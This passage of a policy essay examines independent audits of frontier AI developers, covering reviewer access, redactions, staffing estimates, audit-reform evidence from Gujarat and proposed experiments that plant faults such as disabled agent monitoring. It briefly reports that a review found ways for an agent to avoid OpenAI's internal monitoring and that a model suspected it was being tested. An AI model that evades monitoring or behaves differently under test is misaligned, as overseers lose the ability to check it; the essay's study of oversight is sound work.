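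METR's test of Anthropic's agent monitoring shows how much one person can do with good access. METR (2026) reports that David Rein, who ran the test for METR, had substantial access to internal systems and could question Anthropic's staff throughout. METR thought none of the vulnerabilities he found severely undermined the main claims in the sabotage report, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. In October METR published a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which found several ways for an agent to avoid it. OpenAI responded that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

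Redactions are harder to deal with, because readers cannot judge the importance of text they cannot see. In its pilot study of four developers, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to guess whether the redactions matter. Other reviewers could easily make the same kind of statement and list the requests that the developer refused.

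Access can also grow during a review. METR and Redwood Research originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient. The return visits improved the report, but OpenAI still decided whether to allow them.

AISI and CAISI do not need developers' money, and AISI has published awkward findings, including how often Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested. But both need developers' cooperation. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country also has reasons to keep them happy, as the FAA's treatment of Boeing suggests. CAISI's independence is the hardest for outsiders to judge, because they cannot read the framework under which it tests.

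### How many reviewers there are

Nobody has published a reliable count of people qualified to review a frontier developer, but a rough calculation can show which legal duties are realistic. The table assumes six developers, as in the White House accord, and reviewers who each work 45 weeks a year. The second row follows the nuclear industry's practice of sending about 20 people for up to six weeks. The other team sizes are guesses.

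| Kind of review | Work per developer each year | Full-time reviewers for six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of compliance with the company's own framework | 8 people for 10 weeks | 11 |
| Inspection on the scale of the nuclear industry's | 20 people for 6 weeks | 16 |
| Continuous assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | 15 people all year | 90 |

If six nonprofits and firms could each provide ten suitable reviewers, and AISI and CAISI could provide 40 between them, there would be about 100. The real number could easily be half or double that, and few of them know security, model training and corporate governance equally well.

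Illinois's annual audits therefore look feasible by 2028. Even if ten more developers came under a similar duty, the simplest kind of audit would require only about 18 more people. Continuous assessment, which the July FRONTIER Act would require of the largest developers, could take nearly everyone available and leave nobody to recheck the work. Cooling-off periods between industry and auditing jobs would make reviewers more independent but shrink the pool for several years. Developers are trying to hire the same people and can usually pay them more.

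A shortage of reviewers would probably reduce the quality of reviews before it stopped them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a thorough way to determine how many staff it needed to oversee delegated work. FAA inspectors' findings often concerned paperwork errors rather than serious hazards. An overstretched AI auditor might similarly confirm that a company had filed every test result without checking whether the tests were any good.

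### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Evidence | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government assigns reviewers and pays them from pooled fees | Good in Gujarat, but only in combination with back-checks | Few reviewers to assign |
| A second team repeats part of the work | Part of the same combination | Many findings are opinions rather than measurements |
| Rotation | Weak; Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reports | Each new reviewer has to learn a complicated company |
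| Liability for false opinions | Little direct evidence | A false opinion may come to light only after a disaster |
| Public inspectors | Mixed | Pay, expertise and political pressure |

The evidence is strongest for assigning reviewers and paying them from pooled fees, but Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of their reform's parts. They think the parts depend on one another. A plant could secretly pay an assigned auditor to lie if nobody repeated the readings, and back-checks would do little if lenient auditors kept attracting customers. Auditors' reported readings jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, under which the government would assign evaluators, might therefore achieve less than the Gujarat reform if nobody rechecked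 the evaluators' work.

Pooled fees would be easy to arrange for AI. A government could charge large developers in proportion to their revenue and pay every reviewer from the proceeds. New York will similarly make large developers share the cost of its new office.

The Gujarat evidence on liability is indirect. Auditors there could already lose their certification for a false report, but that risk evidently deterred few of them while the regulator hardly checked. The threat of a lawsuit might fail in the same way if nobody looked for bad audits until after a catastrophe. The July FRONTIER Act would rule out most such lawsuits anyway.

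A related experiment in the same state, summarised on Grantome, a database of research grants, found that more frequent government inspections improved compliance only modestly. The inspections were expensive because officials had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. That cost would matter much less with six developers than with thousands of factories. The FAA's experience is a more serious warning because frontier developers, like aircraft makers such as Boeing, are few, large and important to the government.

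None of these changes would give a reviewer access. Assigning an auditor achieves little if the developer can still decide which logs the auditor sees, so a law would also need a right of access like the one in the July FRONTIER Act.

### Testing the reviewers

Governments could test whether choosing and paying a reviewer affects the findings by having two teams review each of the six developers with the same access. The developer would choose and pay one team, and the government would assign the other and pay it from a pool. If who chose and paid the teams made no difference, either team would be equally likely to be the harsher one. The assigned team would then be harsher at all six developers only about 1.6% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence of a problem. Five of six would be much weaker evidence, because five or more would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Including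 smaller AI companies could give a clearer answer.

A few people at a developer could measure how well informed reviewers are by secretly planting faults for them to find. For instance, they might switch off monitoring for some harmless agents, or remove a required test from the records. One review team would have access to the full logs and to staff, while another would see only the documents that developers normally share. If the first team found eight of ten faults and the second found two, legislators would have good reason to require access to logs and staff.

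The same exercise could reveal a lack of independence if an outside body kept each team's working notes. If a team recorded eight faults in its notes but mentioned only three in its report, it would have known enough to warn the public, and giving it deeper access would not fix the omission.
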